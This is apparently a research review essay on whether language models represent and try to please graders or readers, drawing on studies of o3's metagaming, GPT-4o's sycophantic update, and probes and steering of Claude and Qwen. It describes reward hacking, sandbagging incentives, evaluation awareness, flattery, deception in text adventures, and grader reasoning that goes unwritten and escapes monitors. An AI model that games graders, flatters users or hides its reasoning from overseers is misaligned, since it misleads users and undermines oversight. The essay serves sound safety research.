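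Teaching a model two opposing beliefs can also suppress one of them. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that the leadership preferred loops and that European law favoured comprehensions. It then correctly named what the law favoured only 27 per cent of the time, but it was right every time when it read only the documents about the law. In some answers, it recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's, so its training to please the leadership seems to have affected even its answers to factual questions.

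The measure also requires a lot of finetuning, with 36 separately finetuned models needed to test one checkpoint on the three coding styles. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to replace such collections with a single model that believes any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training claims and 86 per cent with 10,000.

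This model could still tell real things from invented ones fairly well, an ability that finetuning on a single false claim tends to damage. But it gave up its beliefs more easily when challenged. A first attempt to use the method to check models' alignment had negative results, partly because the small models already tended to act as if they believed ordinary test prompts. Further training to stop the model from mentioning the prompt made the beliefs look stronger, but that training rewarded the same thing the main test measured.

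### Models that recognise the test

The easiest method would be to state the grader's preference in an ordinary prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this, and both the early and the late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the preference it stated. But the late checkpoint shifted no more than the early one, and in many comparisons less, which is the opposite of the result with the documents.

The researchers think the explicit conflict in the prompt made the situation look like a test. In one case, GPT-5.5, a newer model, treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. A model that does this because it expects evaluators to approve is still trying to please a grader, but the measure counts it as siding with users. The late checkpoint was also generally less responsive to instructions in a prompt, which would by itself reduce its shift.

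Both explanations are plausible, but one reason to distrust the prompts is that they did not show the increase that the researchers expected and had found with documents. That reason would be much weaker if the document results were wrong, so the difference between the two methods leaves some doubt about how much reward-seeking grew.

When a model learns a belief from documents, the prompt contains no conflict for it to notice. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 outputs for signs that a model suspected the implanted information was fake. They found one clear case, in which a reward-hacking model wrote that what it had learned about grading might be "a red herring". Such a search can find only suspicions that a model writes down, and the researchers expect more capable models to be better at recognising that someone has altered their beliefs.

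### From graders back to readers

The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave. Most of the tasks were short and involved code, and the grader in the documents was a program. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested, since a model that reasons about graders during tasks that use tools may still use rules of thumb about user satisfaction in chat. They add that a model trained on human ratings could be most aware of what earns reward in conversations, because that is where it was rewarded. Their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

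The experiments also don't test the reader account. The "users" in the documents were millions of developers who shared a preference about quotation marks, and no particular person was waiting to read the code. A model that ignored this group's preference might still respond to one person's feelings about a poem she had written.

The same method could be adapted to test that. One copy of a model could read documents in which beginner poets find blunt criticism useful, and another copy documents in which it makes them give up. Both sets would have to describe the same grader with the same fixed preference, because otherwise the model might assume that the grader wants whatever beginners like. If the first copy then gave the poet blunter comments than the second, its beliefs about readers would have influenced what it wrote. It would be harder to show that the model had predicted this poet's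 reaction, since it could be following a general rule about beginners learned from the documents.

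## What models write about graders, and what deployed systems show

Implanting opposite beliefs in two copies of a model can show that a grader's preferences affect the model's output, but not what the model thinks its grader is when nobody has described one. Some evidence of that comes from reasoning models such as o3, which write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some of those notes are about who or what will score the answer.

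### A rise during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked such notes through part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training.

In tabletop games, "metagaming" means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task itself doesn't describe. For example, a model asked to repair a program is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests will run afterwards when the task mentions none. The reasoning still counts if it is wrong about the tests or doesn't settle whether the model is in training, in an evaluation or in real use. Reasoning about grading doesn't count if the task fully explains how the work will be graded.

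An automated monitor flagged metagaming in the chains of thought on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will lie or cheat under pressure, and on hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses to measure capability. The flagged share rose on both over the training run. A narrower kind of remark, that the task looked like a test of alignment, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on the engineering problems. The model had not trained on alignment tasks, so it had never earned reward for making such remarks on them.

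A model that reasons at greater length will mention graders more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this effect on Log Falsification, a test in which an agent has to record measurements that break a limit and may have an incentive to fake them. The share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so length can't explain the rise on that test.

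The researchers also showed the model records of earlier sessions and asked which were real and which were evaluations. Its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. The change was apparently more in how readily the model mentioned tests than in how well it recognised them.

The consequence of a high score also mattered. One set of questions came with a warning that scoring above a certain threshold would stop the model's deployment, and a second version came with a warning that scoring below it would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this reasoning were a habit triggered by words such as "threshold", it should have appeared in both. But in the second version, trying hard also helped the model get deployed, so it had no dilemma to reason about. The difference may only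 show that the model writes more about graders when its instructions conflict.

### Who the imagined judge is

The published excerpts come from the end of this training stage, and the judge differs from one excerpt to another. In an excerpt from a programming task with no solution, the judge is a program, and the model wrote about "hidden tests not visible" that might run on its code.

On Log Falsification, the model considered several automated graders. It wrote "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability", then considered a classifier that would sort its response into a category, then a check for certain keywords. A keyword check would give the model no reaction to predict. The first guess comes closest to the reader account, since a model that wants to seem believable has to predict how someone will take its text. But that guess is about convincing a language model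 scorer and leaves out the person who will rely on the log.

In another test scenario, the model fills in a survey privately, and then an "AI Safety Review Board" asks for a copy of its answers. In one excerpt, the model considered a "hidden evaluation" beyond the board that might compare the two sets of answers. In another, it looked for the answer that would "produce 'CORRECT'" and wrote that it cared only about the grade for that conversation. That excerpt doesn't indicate whether a person or a program gives the grade, and the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

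The model mostly refers to people as "they". When it was told not to use code on a set of questions, it wrote that "they may monitor" and decided to obey. "They" might be OpenAI's staff, outside testers or nobody in particular.

The model also developed its own vocabulary. It rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in the run, but later used them more often, and increasingly for something outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after a lot of reading by hand. The model also wrote "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely for things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Because meanings shifted during training, the ordinary sense of a word, such as people for "watchers" or a machine for "scoreboard", is a poor guide to what the model meant by it.

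The excerpts show a model representing that something will score its work, with changing guesses about what that something is and what it checks. That is enough for the representation part of the grader account, which doesn't require a settled picture of the grader. None of the excerpts mentions how a user would feel about an answer. This is only weak evidence against the reader account, because the researchers chose the excerpts to illustrate reasoning about oversight, and the tasks didn't involve a user hoping for praise, such as someone sharing a poem.

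In a forum discussion of the study, a co-author added that when the model solved very simple coding problems or answered a single, somewhat vague chat question about AI research, it wrote almost nothing about oversight or feedback. A beginner's request for comments on her poem is more like that chat question than like an engineering task, so if she gets a warm reply, written reasoning about graders is probably not the cause.

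### From the notes to the behaviour

A model can write about a judge without acting on what it writes. On the survey test, the model considered more and more possibilities for what might earn reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on, which suggests some connection to action. OpenAI's earlier work on the released o3 found that remarks about being tested influenced how often it misbehaved. Still, the experiments with contrastive beliefs are better evidence that a model uses its beliefs about the judge, because they changed the belief itself.

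Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the last checkpoint of this stage with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The results differed sharply between tests. In the table, "Sandbagging" is the set of questions where a high score stops deployment.

| Test | Metagaming, before safety training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
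|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not stated | not stated |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers leave open two explanations for the fall on Log Falsification. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, and so had little cause to think about scoring. Or it may have learned to leave thoughts about scoring out of its notes while still acting on them.

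The other two rows are some evidence against the idea that safety training taught o3 never to write about graders, since it still does so in more than half of its attempts at the coding task. But the training could have stopped o3 from writing about graders only in situations like the ones it covered, and Log Falsification may resemble those more closely. Written notes can't settle this, because a model may represent a grader without mentioning it.

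### How often it appears in real use

The study also sampled real traffic. An initial search flagged passages, which people then reviewed. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of recent conversations within OpenAI that used Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT metagames three times as often as Codex. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the rates are not comparable between models, and the ChatGPT figure is a share of turns, while the Codex figure is a share of conversations. Suppose ChatGPT conversations average 10 assistant turns. If every confirmed turn came from a different conversation, 0.3 per cent of conversations would contain one, which is 30 times the Codex rate. If the confirmed turns filled whole conversations of 10 turns, the figure would be 0.03 per cent. One sample also came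 from a company's own staff and the other from the public, and the two groups ask for different things.

Both figures are probably too low, because reviewers can discard false alarms but can't find passages that the search missed or thoughts that the model never wrote down. The rates are far below those in the table partly because researchers designed the tests in the table to put a model in a difficult position, which most users never do.

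The model showed no awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. These conversations are rare, but they are fairly clear examples of a model writing for a scorer when its text was going to an ordinary reader.

### A dispute over how to read the transcripts

Later in 2026, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that researchers were reading far too much into such transcripts. The critic objected mainly to the phrase "outside the narrative of the scenario". A game's rulebook separates what belongs to the game from what doesn't, the critic reasoned, but a model has only the text of its prompt, and whether grading is part of the task depends on what the prompt's writer intended.

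A student who pastes in an essay question before an exam probably wants the model to consider what the examiner is looking for, while someone who pastes it in out of curiosity does not. To tell them apart, the model has to think about who is asking and why, which may itself count as metagaming.

The critic's favourite example was a transcript in which o3, at the end of its capabilities training, read a benchmark question and had to say whether it was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model wrote at length about where the question might come from and what answer its author would accept. The critic thought this was reasonable because the question can hardly be understood otherwise, and admitted looking up the dataset's paper to work out the official answer.

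One of the study's authors replied that this transcript was included to show how confusing the reasoning can get, and that the critic had treated the most confusing case as typical while skipping clearer ones. In some of those, the model refers to a monitor or scoring process that isn't mentioned in the task. The author agreed that the study should have explained the example better and that the concept is loosely defined. The study also states that metagaming is not harmful in itself, so the critic was partly attacking a judgement that the researchers had not made.

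The two disagreed less about what the transcripts prove than the tone of their exchange suggests. The author had already written that these chains of thought are so long and indirect that they fit many incompatible explanations of why the model acted.

The dispute over the definition matters little to whether a model represents a judge, because a model that writes about hidden tests has represented them, whether or not it was supposed to. The dispute matters more for the percentages, because the monitor had to apply the boundary that the critic considers undefined, and the critic could not find the monitor's instructions. Even so, a monitor that applies a vague standard the same way to every checkpoint can detect a real increase, though the exact size of that increase is less meaningful.

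The critic also drew a distinction close to the one between the habit and grader accounts. In everyday use, the critic saw mostly reflexes, such as stock phrases that a model presumably picked up from a lenient automated judge. The model could correctly explain why a particular user disliked these phrases, then use them again in the same conversation. If this is right, the model represented its reader's reaction accurately, but its output still followed the habit.

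The critic accepted that models pursue a grader's approval on tasks that look like graded exercises, and took the contrastive belief results as evidence of this. The author thought the critic was relying too heavily on personal experience, and that models also exploit flaws in coding tasks fairly regularly in ordinary use. The critic found this plausible and consistent with models behaving differently in different contexts. The exchange ended with neither having counts from ordinary use to show how common each kind of behaviour is.

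### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

The best-known public case of feedback training going wrong involved GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model and so produced no such notes. The evidence is what its developer changed and how the model then behaved.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

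OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A poet may click thumbs-up when the model praises her poem and feel misled a month later when a magazine rejects it, but the rating records only her first reaction.

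In a second, more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was the added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

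OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests that a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because users liked it, despite the expert testers' concerns.

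That approval was a poor safeguard because the trial relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If users tend to reward agreeable answers at first sight, a model trained on their ratings will look good in a trial that uses the same kind of ratings.

### Why habit is enough to explain the episode

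Changing the balance between two reward signals can make a model much more flattering even if it learns nothing new about its users. Suppose a frank reply to the poet scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.6 lower on user ratings. If training counts the ratings at half weight, the frank reply scores 0.1 higher overall, but at full weight the flattering one scores 0.2 higher.

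If the model starts by giving each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy flatters the poet 27 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. The numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights. But the calculation doesn't depend on who the poet is, so a general tendency to praise would earn the extra reward.

The episode doesn't rule out the reader account. A model that predicted each user's first reaction and had been trained to earn a thumbs-up would also have flattered most people. Replies to users who dislike flattery might have distinguished the two accounts, but OpenAI published no breakdown by type of user.

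The company observed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This is about the closest documented case to a model that both remembers its users and learns from their ratings. But memory could increase flattery just by making a conversation feel friendlier, as a stranger's chat history may have done in SycoDrift.

The quick change to the system prompt doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because instructions can weaken a habit or change what a model tries to achieve with its reader.

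### What became of the thumbs-up signal

In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, and to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities and influence their conversations with real-time feedback. In its second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

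OpenAI did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs-up data, or explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. It still described the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reward for long-term satisfaction would at least penalise praise that people later regret, but a model could still earn it through better habits, such as naming one weakness in every poem it reviews.

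The work by Sodhi and colleagues shows that in 2026 OpenAI was still studying reward models trained on ordinary users' feedback, but not how much weight users' ratings now carry in training ChatGPT itself.

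## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, and change them to see what happens to the text. They can do this when the model's behaviour and written reasoning leave unclear what it represents.

### Probes and steering

Imagine a tiny network whose state consists of two numbers just before it comments on a poem. Over many conversations, the first number is about 3 when the poet is a beginner and about 1 when she is an editor. The second is 4 whenever the prompt contains a poem. A researcher could tell beginners from editors by checking whether the first number is above 2.

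A real model has thousands of activations for each token, so a probe has to combine them. The commonest kind, a linear probe, calculates

P(beginner | h) = σ( w·h + b )

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The researcher fits w and b on labelled conversations, then tests the probe on new ones, without changing the language model.

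Steering does change the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + α·v

The direction v is often the average state in one group of conversations minus the average in another, and α sets the size of the change. In the tiny network, subtracting 2 from the first number makes a beginner's state look like an editor's. If the comments become franker, the first number has some influence on them. If the tone depends only on the second number, the comments stay the same even though the probe was right every time, because the information about the poet in the first number doesn't affect the tone.

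Steering can mislead because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, and because one direction can carry several kinds of information. A careful experiment therefore also includes steering in random directions of the same length.

A probe can also succeed just by picking up words that are in the prompt. If beginners tend to write "I just started", a probe that detects traces of this phrase will identify many of them, whether or not the model has formed any picture of the poet. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor and a ceiling:

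share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy of predictions made from simple inputs, such as the wording, without the model's help. The ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from everything in the input. Suppose that predictions from wording alone identify beginners correctly 80 per cent of the time and the best possible prediction is right 90 per cent of the time. A probe that is right 82 per cent of the time has achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement over wording alone.

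A probe's raw score can also fall because new data contain less information to recover, even if the model represents that information no worse. In one of Garg's controlled tasks, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent.

### What a model represents about its user

In 2024, a team at Harvard used probes and steering to build a chatbot dashboard that displayed the model's apparent guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation. Users could change a guess, which changed the chatbot's answers.

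Garg computed a text-only baseline for these probes and found that the surface wording of the conversations predicted the users' traits about as accurately as the activations did. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model represented its user, though it doesn't rule this out. The dashboard's edits are separate evidence, because a text-only baseline can't explain why changing the activations changes the answers.

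*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) started from 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and social class. It reports that models also encode these traits when users give only indirect evidence of them, and that this affects the models' responses.

Probes trained on prompts that state a user's traits may not work well on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. The first set had apparently learned to detect the cues more than what the model infers from ordinary conversation.

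The study's method starts from a model's inferences about the user, which may be wrong. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts, and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, such as education, gender and trust in AI. They treated the probabilities each model assigned to the options as its beliefs.

They then trained one small map to compress the model's state after a conversation into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model. Training adjusted only the two maps, to make the second copy's answers match the first copy's beliefs. The second copy received the questions but not the conversation, so all its information about the user had to come through the 128 numbers.

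To test whether these numbers could change a model's belief, the researchers used them to steer each model from one value of an attribute to another, such as from male to female. In Llama, this changed 78 per cent of the answers about that attribute, while steering on the original activations changed 21 per cent and steering in a random direction changed 13 per cent. The advantage over the original activations was smaller in OLMo (23 percentage points) and Qwen (13 points). Qwen's answers were also easy to change, since a random direction changed 27 per cent of them.

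These percentages are for questions about the user, which the maps were trained on, so they show control over what the model reports. Further tests provide evidence that the beliefs also affect other text. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's belief about a user's intent without changing the harmful request, the model's tendency to refuse also changed.

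In Llama, steering one attribute also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. Steering the model's estimate of a user's intent might therefore also change its estimate of how educated or trusting she is, which makes it harder to tell which estimate affected the refusals.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how the model would behave after edits to its internal state. As an example of a harmful belief, the study describes a model that infers that its user is paranoid and then reinforces her fears.

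Together, these studies are good evidence that models represent traits of their users and that some of those representations affect what the models write. But the reader account requires models to predict how a user will react to a particular sentence, and none of these experiments measures such a prediction.

A researcher could look for a prediction of the user's reaction inside the model by collecting real users' reactions to its replies and training a probe to predict each reaction from the activations while the model is still writing. The baseline would predict the same reaction from the prompt and the draft so far. If the probe beat that baseline, steering along the probe's direction should show whether the prediction affects the rest of the reply. Running the same test on the model from before RLHF would show what feedback training had added. The distillation study can't show this because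 all three of its models had already been through instruction training.

### Probing for what people prefer

Some researchers have looked for approval directly. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) gave Ouro-2.6B-Thinking pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and tried to tell from the model's activations which reply the crowdworker had preferred. The model runs the same layers four times for every token.

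A linear probe identified the preferred reply in 61.5 per cent of 8,000 test pairs, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9 per cent. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8 per cent of the time, so the probes were detecting more than length, but their accuracy was not far above chance. Sharma and colleagues' regression, built on GPT-4's comparisons of the replies, reached 71.3 per cent on other pairs from the same dataset, so those comparisons were a better guide to preference than this small model's internal state.

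In the first version of the paper, a small network trained on the activations picked the preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time, and a linear probe did so 84.5 per cent of the time. Kirin concluded from these results that the model stored preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a separate value for each. The latest version withdraws that evidence.

The 95.2 per cent accuracy came mostly from the order of the replies. The test always presented the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. The linear probe had a different problem: its test examples included mirror images of its training examples.

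Even with clean data, a linear probe can't show whether a model stores preference as a comparison. Applied to the difference between two replies' activations, its score is

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

The right-hand side is the difference between two scores, each computed from one reply alone, so both kinds of storage would give the same result. A nonlinear network given both replies together scored 0.7 points higher than one given them separately (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4). How the model stores preference is therefore still unresolved.

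Kirin had compared three versions of Ouro using a less accurate procedure, which gives a little evidence on where the signal comes from. The probe scored 55.5 per cent on the base model, 56.5 per cent on the Thinking version and 57.0 per cent on a version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning, so most of this weak signal was already in the base model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, however, and the models were reading finished replies written by other systems rather than writing their own.

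*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the deeper layers of policies used in RLHF, two answers with the same human label (both preferred or both rejected) had more similar activations than two answers with different labels. Answers with similar activations also tended to get similar scores from the reward model.

The researchers then gave the reward model access to the policy's activations, and policies trained with the resulting rewards won more often on a chat benchmark. The activations evidently contained information useful for scoring, but it was the reward model that extracted it, and similarity between two preferred answers could come from a shared style. The comparison doesn't show that the policy uses an estimate of approval when it writes.

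### A "reward subsystem" that tracks correct answers

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines reward as 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if not, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval or preference.

For a partly written solution s, the study defines the value as the probability that the model will end up with a correct answer if it continues from there:

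V(s) = E[ r | s ]

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate V, the average final result (0 or 1) over possible continuations. They found that the probe could rely on less than 1 per cent of the activations in a layer, which they call "value neurons". It estimated V with some success even before the model wrote the first word of its answer.

A second set, named "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain, tracks changes in value from one paragraph to the next:

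δ = γ·V(s_new) − V(s_old)

The constant γ discounts later rewards. If a solution has a 30 per cent chance of success and the next paragraph raises it to 80 per cent, δ is 0.5 when γ is 1. In the study's examples, activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy dropped to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons barely affected it. For one layer, the researchers also tested recall of facts, and accuracy on that test changed by less than 4 points.

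Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. A simpler difficulty is that a model that loses something it needs for arithmetic will get more problems wrong, whether or not it was using an estimate of its own success.

The result is somewhat relevant to the grader account when the grader is a program that checks answers. Such a program rewards correct answers, so a neuron that tracks correctness also tracks reward. Distinguishing the two would require problems on which a wrong answer earns the reward. The value neurons have no obvious counterpart in the case of the beginner's poem, which has no correct answer.

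### Unwritten awareness of graders in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one underlying model, reports much more direct measurements of grader awareness. They concern coding tasks used in training. In many of these tasks, a language model graded aspects of the work. Anthropic analyzed a different version of the model from the final Mythos 5 and warns that the results might differ significantly for the released version.

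The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into a short description in words. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the text the model wrote in each attempt and generated a description for each token. An automated judge flagged attempts with descriptions that mentioned grading. Claude then reviewed the flagged attempts along with the surrounding text and sorted them into two kinds. "Nominal" awareness meant the description only mentioned that a grader existed, while "exploitative" awareness meant the model seemed to be considering how a grader would interpret its actions.

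Almost none of this awareness appeared in the model's written text, including its reasoning. The awareness was mostly nominal rather than exploitative. Both kinds were much more common in coding tasks that Anthropic had classed as high risk for "grader hacking", where a model exploits a language model grader. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in those tasks. The card charts these rates but gives no overall percentage.

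In one example from the monitoring of Mythos 5's training, a repository's history contained the finished solution, and the task didn't prohibit looking at it. The model used the solution and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. At that point, the description of its activations included a reference to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not just like matching the grader.

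Anthropic says the descriptions can contain made-up details and, by themselves, show only that the model associates its situation with some concept. To check them, the researchers compared the activations with directions built from pairs of prompts, such as one that said the assistant was writing code and another that added that a language model would grade its style. The activations matched these directions more closely in the high-risk tasks, and more closely still in attempts that the first method had flagged. A third method, which breaks activations into separate features, did not detect grader awareness.

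A writer working with Mythos 5 became furious about mistakes in its drafts. The model's written reasoning treated her complaints as fair criticism, but the same tool, applied to the model's activations, described her as abusive and manipulative. If that description was accurate, the model represented its reader quite differently from how it wrote about her. However, this is one case from an unreliable tool, and the description again covered what the user was like without predicting how she would react to the next draft.

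In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the model's tendency to reason about grading a trend worth watching, though its effects on behaviour appeared modest. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a secondary summary of that card, reports unprompted awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes. This figure is a poor baseline for Mythos 5 because it comes from a different model and sample.

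*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the card's evaluators were mostly from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the newer card, in which Claude judged whether descriptions of Claude's activations showed awareness. The comparison using pairs of prompts is useful partly because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement in the same way.

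During training, awareness in the high-risk tasks rose on all three of Anthropic's measures: nominal awareness, exploitative awareness, and flags from a monitor that searched the written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist. Nominal awareness rose more clearly than exploitative awareness. The monitor flagged far fewer attempts than the autoencoder, which suggests that counts based on written reasoning, like those for o3, can miss many cases. The trend resembles the one in o3's notes, but it occurred in a different company's model and mostly did not appear in the text.

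### What changed when researchers suppressed it

The researchers next steered the model away from grader awareness, weakly enough to leave the quality of its output nearly intact. They measured three habits in its messages to users: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common, and the reward the model earned for its behaviour fell. The reward fell most when they used the direction built from the most specific prompt, which was about using a style that exploits a language model judge.

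The affected behaviours that Anthropic counted were therefore matters of communication style. Anthropic says the content of the solutions and the way the model implemented them changed little, but it did not quantify effects beyond the three habits and the reward. It had also chosen the habits because it believed that graders encouraged them. Suppressing the awareness caused no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. The researchers did not test whether strengthening the awareness would make the model exploit its graders more.

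These results meet two of the grader account's requirements, since the model represented being graded and that representation affected what it wrote. But the effect could still be a kind of habit. An internal signal that the text is being graded might trigger self-praise without any prediction of what the grader would think of it, just as a liking for red triggered encouragement in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Contrastive belief experiments can distinguish habit from prediction because they change what the grader likes while the model is still being graded.

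When Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the original prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real coding work inside the company. But when Claude tells a user how carefully it followed her instructions, training might still have shaped that text for a grader, even if nothing inside the model referred to a grader as it wrote.

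### Steering between a human and an automated grader

If a model treats a human evaluator and a program as the same audience, shifting its activations from one towards the other should barely change its behavior. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, tests this on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that gave the same task, but one prompt in each pair said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. They averaged the difference between the two prompts' final activations across all pairs, then added it to or subtracted it from one layer's activations while the model worked on other tasks.

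Different activations for the two prompts are unsurprising because the prompts contain different words, but the direction also affected the model's behavior on other tasks. Pushing the activations towards the automated grader made the model more likely to take lethal or power-seeking actions in simulated scenarios and text adventures, and less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In some of its reasoning on that test, the model identified the correct answer but chose the popular mistake because it expected a trivia quiz to mark it correct.

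Pushing towards the human evaluator had broadly the opposite effects. On tasks with a flawed grading rule, the model became willing to give a better answer even though it would score lower. But in the text adventures, it deceived and manipulated other characters more often. One researcher guessed that this was because people, unlike a grading script, can be deceived.

The human direction also made the model more sycophantic on three benchmarks. The researchers list this among their lower-confidence results, but it is the most relevant to the beginner's poem. A model that expects a human to judge its comments might flatter the beginner more because it predicts that people enjoy praise, or because it has learned that text for people is warm. When the researchers translated the human direction into words, they got terms such as "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", which fit either explanation.

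The two kinds of prompt differ in both audience and criterion, since a script checks whether an answer is correct while a person judges its overall quality. A commenter on the post separated these differences by writing prompts for all four combinations of audience and criterion, including a program that rates quality and a person who checks answers against a key. The table shows some results of steering gently with each difference. In each cell, the first figure is for steering towards the human or quality side, and the second is for the machine or correctness side.

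| Direction | Lethal choice in a simulated scenario | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (both differences) | 54% / 88% | 13 / 23 | 87.0% / 82.3% |
| Human or machine only | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 | 87.0% / 83.8% |
| Quality or correctness only | 56% / 78% | 18 / 15 | 84.8% / 84.2% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 18 / 17 | 84.1% / 85.1% |

The reward-hacking gap compares an answer's score under a flawed grading rule with its general quality. Most of the effect on this gap and on truthfulness comes from who does the grading. The choice of grader has no effect on the rate of lethal choices, which varies with the difference between quality and correctness. At three times the strength, even a random direction changed the rate of lethal choices by 18 points and the rate of leaking secrets by 46, so the results on harmful actions are much less reliable than the others.

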